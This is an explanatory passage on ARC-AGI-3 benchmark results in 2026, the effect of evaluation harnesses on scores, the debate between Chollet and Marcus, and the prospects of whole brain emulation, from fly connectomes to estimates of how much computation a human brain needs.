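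ARC Prize also runs a competition in which entries must work offline on private puzzles with limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI, according to her group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). These results are harder to dismiss than a company's own figures because the teams published their code and never saw the puzzles.

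Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. When the test was released in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report (Faisal, 2026).

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
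| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

(The Opus 4.6 score is ARC Prize's revised figure. The foundation first reported 0.25%.)

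ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098 and that the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 games, 25 of them public, so the hidden set that ARC Prize uses for these scores contains at most 110, and the cheaper run cost at least $170 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game. On the standard harness, Astra cost almost twice as much with reasoning switched off as with reasoning at its maximum, presumably because it plans worse without reasoning and so makes more moves.

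### What a harness does

A harness is the software between a model and a task. For ARC-AGI-3, it turns each frame of the game into text, sends the text to the model and carries out the move the model outputs. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness also determines how much of the game's history the model's input includes.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and identified three recurring reasoning errors that kept both below 1%. When OpenAI examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, it blamed much of the confusion on the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out again anything it had not written down. The harness also discarded the oldest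 messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 characters if each cell takes one, so the model could see at most the last 40 or so frames.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the history summarized instead of cut off when it got too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now reports results both ways.

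The two figures for Astra therefore measure different things. With the standard harness, every company's model gets the same plain interface and has to choose which notes to keep. With the provider's context management, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning, which helped far more than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% this way with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% were comparing results from two different tests. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a stricter rule and treats even a change to the game's description as creating a new test.

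Saved reasoning and automatic summaries contain no information about ARC beyond what the model worked out for itself, so the harness did not solve the games. By contrast, a harness that people write for a particular game can contain their own knowledge of that game. In tests with Duke University, The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The standard figure is the right one for comparing how well models learn, but the higher figure seems fairer for judging whether current AI can do what a person does in these games, since people don't forget their plans after every move.

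### How much the scores prove

With its own context management and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

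The test still doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. His formula divides by priors and by all relevant experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves within the game. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games beforehand without lowering its score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, had already concluded that the reasoning of leading models was limited by what their training covered, which allows a new kind of overfitting even when the exact puzzles are secret.

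There is some evidence that this happened with ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly true.

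*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Skeptics can use this to argue that the high scores of late 2026, such as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, don't show general intelligence, but it equally implies that the low scores they cited earlier, such as 0.5%, didn't show a lack of it.

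The games are also much tidier than most work, with fixed rules, definite goals, and moves that always have the same effect in the same situation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works, and none met the organization's standard for its employees. The six included the models with the highest scores on the Epoch index, one of which had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

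### What Chollet and Marcus predicted

Chollet said in 2024 that language models had become a detour on the way to AGI, and that making them larger would not solve ARC. He was largely right about models that answer directly. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, companies increased training enormously, but the ARC-AGI-1 score rose by only five points. Developers then raised scores substantially by using RL to train models to reason. Chollet revised his view of the systems when o3 succeeded, and called its result a surprising and important advance.

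Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". As a forecast of what AI systems would be able to do, this was wrong. Two months later he made predictions that are easier to judge, listing five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. They include working as a competent cook in any kitchen and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The prediction about cooking still stands. The one about proofs already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's unreleased model has put many of its own proofs into Lean, although Marcus meant any proof in the literature.

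Both men reply that the successful systems are no longer just large networks. Chollet suggested in 2024 that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning much as program synthesis searches through programs. Marcus argued in a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that these models did better when they could run Python, a symbolic system with rules and variables. In another example, ARC Prize awarded its first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python. According to Faisal, the winning paper of 2026, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, gives a model its complete game history and lets it search that history with code.

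When Astra can use such tools, it builds them itself. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against the game. This is close to the division of labor Chollet recommended, in which a network proposes programs and exact execution tests them.

Defenders of the current approach reply that these abilities grew out of language models and needed no new architecture. People first got models to reason step by step by asking them to, and developers later trained models to do it without being asked. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to be trained into models in the same way. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned through RL to check its own work, without a separate search program. The strongest evidence is that Astra reached its 99.9% score without a code interpreter. It tracked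 the games in a shorthand it invented, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves.

Marcus could count those notes as further support, since they contain symbols and the shorthand has rules, but then almost any written reasoning would be neurosymbolic, and the claim that AI needs symbols would rule out very little. If he means that engineers have to build the symbolic part by hand, as they did for AlphaGeometry, Astra's result on these games is evidence against him. The Python interpreter is an intermediate case, since people designed it but the model learned when and how to use it. Marcus seems to have been right that exact symbolic operations are useful and wrong about how hard it would be for networks to acquire them.

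The skeptics also reply that passing a test is not the same as having general intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, and ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Marcus also disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result. A bigger problem for the skeptics is that each test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 under six months if models may use their own context management.

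Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Coming up with new ideas isn't easy for ordinary people either. If they also find the test hard, a low score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability that every human has.

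## Copying the human brain

Chollet, Marcus and LeCun disagree about what a machine needs in order to think. Copying a human brain might avoid that question, because a good enough copy should think even if nobody understands why. Researchers call this approach whole brain emulation. It differs from brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from neuroscience without copying anyone's brain. Artificial neural networks are brain-inspired because their units loosely resemble neurons.

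An emulation also has to behave like the original person for the same internal reasons, so imitation isn't enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The internal match has to hold down to some chosen level of detail, and nobody yet knows which level is enough.

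### Scanning, translation and simulation

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the work into three stages.

**Scanning** records the brain's structure. The methods that show every connection destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The images have to be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibers, which are about 50 nanometers wide.

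**Translation** turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People then correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modelers still have to choose equations for how each neuron and synapse behaves, and they can get only some of the numbers in those equations from the images.

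**Simulation** runs the model on a computer and connects it to a body, real or virtual, so that it has something to sense and control.

None of this requires a theory of intelligence, but translation does require a good theory of neurons.

### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

The adult fruit fly has the largest brain for which researchers have a complete, corrected wiring diagram. A team finished imaging a female fly's brain in 2018 and traced 120 of its neurons, at 11.2 hours of human work each. At that rate, the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 working years. The FlyWire project instead used AI for the first tracing and spent 33 person-years correcting it. Its map, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Google, the research campus HHMI Janelia and partners have since mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal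 cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*).

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a simple model of the whole fruit fly brain. In their model, each neuron has a voltage that rises or falls when its neighbors fire and drifts back to its resting level between these inputs. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest and each synapse changes its voltage by 0.25 millivolts. A neighbor with 40 synapses onto it raises the voltage by 10 millivolts and makes it fire. If an inhibitory neighbor with 20 synapses fires at the same moment, the voltage rises by only 10 − 5 = 5 millivolts, and the neuron does not fire.

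Shiu's team gave every synapse in the brain the same strength, the only number they had to fit. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends its feeding tube. They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and compared the predictions with experiments that recorded, silenced or activated those neurons in real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests covered only a few circuits that biologists already knew well. The model also had no body, so "reproducing" a behavior meant activating the right neurons.

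### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Real synapses differ in strength, and an electron microscope can't measure that strength directly. In the example above, if the inhibitory synapses were half as strong as the others, the total would be 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the neuron would fire. Many real neurons also fire without input, which none do in Shiu's model.

Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread beyond the synapse and change how other neurons behave for seconds or hours. Flies have roughly 50 genes for one family of these chemicals, the neuropeptides, and Shiu's model includes none of their slower effects. The best evidence that these effects matter comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, for more than 23,000 pairs in total. Signals often traveled differently from what the wiring predicted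 because of chemical signaling outside the synapses.

A wiring diagram also leaves out how a brain learns. It shows the brain at the moment of death and may contain the fly's memories, but it doesn't show the rules by which experience strengthens, weakens or rewires connections. Without those rules, an emulation of a person couldn't learn new things the way that person did.

Attempts to simulate the roundworm C. elegans suggest how hard it would be to copy a human brain. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet the best simulations reproduce only basic behaviors such as crawling in a zigzag.

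Training can supply some of the values missing from a wiring diagram, such as the strengths of connections. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modeled part of the fly's visual system using its known wiring, left the connection strengths adjustable, and trained the model to detect motion in film clips. Many of its neurons came to respond like the same types of neuron in real flies, even though the model wasn't trained on recordings from flies. Wiring and a task may therefore determine much of how neurons respond. However, training can also produce a model that behaves correctly but works differently from the real brain.

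### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* explains that Eon had connected the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation.

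Neuroscientists, including some who want uploading to work, mostly rejected Eon's claim to have uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports their objections that the model seemed to lack a nerve cord and that Eon had published no data. In a post quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

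The missing nerve cord is a serious gap. A map of the fly's entire nervous system published in June 2026 suggests that much of the control of behavior comes from local circuits spread through the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If Eon's model had no such circuits, some other software must have turned the simulated brain's output into leg movements, and a viewer can't tell from a video how much the brain and that software each contributed.

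In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through an artificial neural network. They trained that network by reinforcement learning, and the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so a realistic walk can't show that the brain behind it is the right one. The researchers think a random network would have worked as well as the worm's, but their reviewers noted that they hadn't tried one. One reviewer also pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. The experiment shows that Eon needed better evidence than a video, but it doesn't show how Eon's fly worked, since Eon had disclosed too little for anyone to reproduce it.

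The release of the male fly's map led to more demonstrations, including flies that seemed to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song and couldn't play others. He states that nobody has uploaded a fly.

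### From fly to mouse to human

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain. Copying the larger brains is harder than these ratios suggest. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed, a cubic millimeter of cortex, contains about as many neurons as a whole fly brain but ten times as many detected synapses.

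*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates how long imaging would take with $100 million worth of microscopes. The last row of the table is the number of neurons multiplied by $100, roughly what it now costs to image, trace and check one neuron in a young zebrafish.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
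| Image data (terabytes) | 80 | 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |
| Imaging time with $100 million of microscopes | – | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 900 times as many microscopes, at a cost of about $90 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $4 million each, the price of one fast type. A group of rich countries could afford either. Checking the reconstructed neurons is the larger problem at present. Experts who corrected neurons in a cubic millimeter of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours on each, and at that pace a whole brain would take about 150 million working years. But the cost of reconstructing a neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to $100, largely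 because of AI, and recent software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors.

Better software won't make up for missing data on how neurons behave. Researchers can record from up to a million neurons at once in a mouse, but only slowly and near the surface of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. To emulate one, researchers would therefore have to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry, and the same rules would have to hold in people.

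### How much computation a brain does

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* is the usual source for estimates of the hardware. One of his methods starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, and allows 1 to 100 operations to process each signal:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS

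Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

A single modern AI chip runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, but it would also need the right program to reproduce a human mind. The same chip can run a weather forecast or a chess engine at the same speed. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that someone already has the right program. It gives the number of operations the program may use each second, but doesn't specify the operations or their order.

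An emulation could also need more computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate, because it has to copy the way the brain works even where a more efficient program would do the same job. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. Storing the model would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest current chips, and moving data between them is harder than doing the arithmetic.

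One group has simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Its connections came from statistics based on brain scans with a resolution of three millimeters, so it is not a copy of a human brain.

### Fast minds and many copies

A perfect emulation of a person would be no smarter than that person, but it could become superintelligent by thinking faster, or many emulations could be superintelligent as a group. Suppose an emulation needs 10¹⁷ FLOPS to run at the speed of a living brain. A computer that performs 10²⁰ FLOPS, equal to about 100,000 current chips, could run it 1,000 times as fast if the chips exchanged data quickly enough. The emulation would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, and a one-day laboratory experiment would seem to it to take almost three years.

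The same computer could instead run 1,000 copies at normal speed, though they might all make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues set the minimum for ASI at outdoing tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand copies running at ten times normal speed would come close to that and need about 20 million chips.

### Which would come first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that research on brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation. This could happen because someone who understood how a few important circuits worked could use the same principles in an ordinary program long before anyone had scanned and modeled all 86 billion neurons.

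KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, suggested that emulation could instead bring an unusually abrupt jump, because people would be "stealing" a finished technology from nature. A 90% complete model might be useless, while the finished one might be as capable as a person. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the same discussion that a jump was likely if emulation came first, but thought this made emulation less likely. As people learned more about the brain, they would probably use that knowledge to improve other AI. A jump would require scanning and computing to get very good while neuroscience stayed poor.

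Machine learning seems likely to reach human level well before emulation does. Language models already do a large part of the research at some AI companies, while nobody has convincingly emulated a worm. Machine learning researchers can test many ideas within days and don't need to know what any biological synapse does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Progress in AI will help them, since AI already does most of the tracing of neurons, but it also makes human-level AI more likely to arrive first.

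Emulation matters more if machine learning stalls, because the human brain is a design known to work. In that case, the most informative early sign would be an emulated worm or fly that behaved correctly in situations its makers had not used to build or tune it. Carboncopies has called for researchers to agree on tests of success, which would make the next claimed upload much easier to judge.
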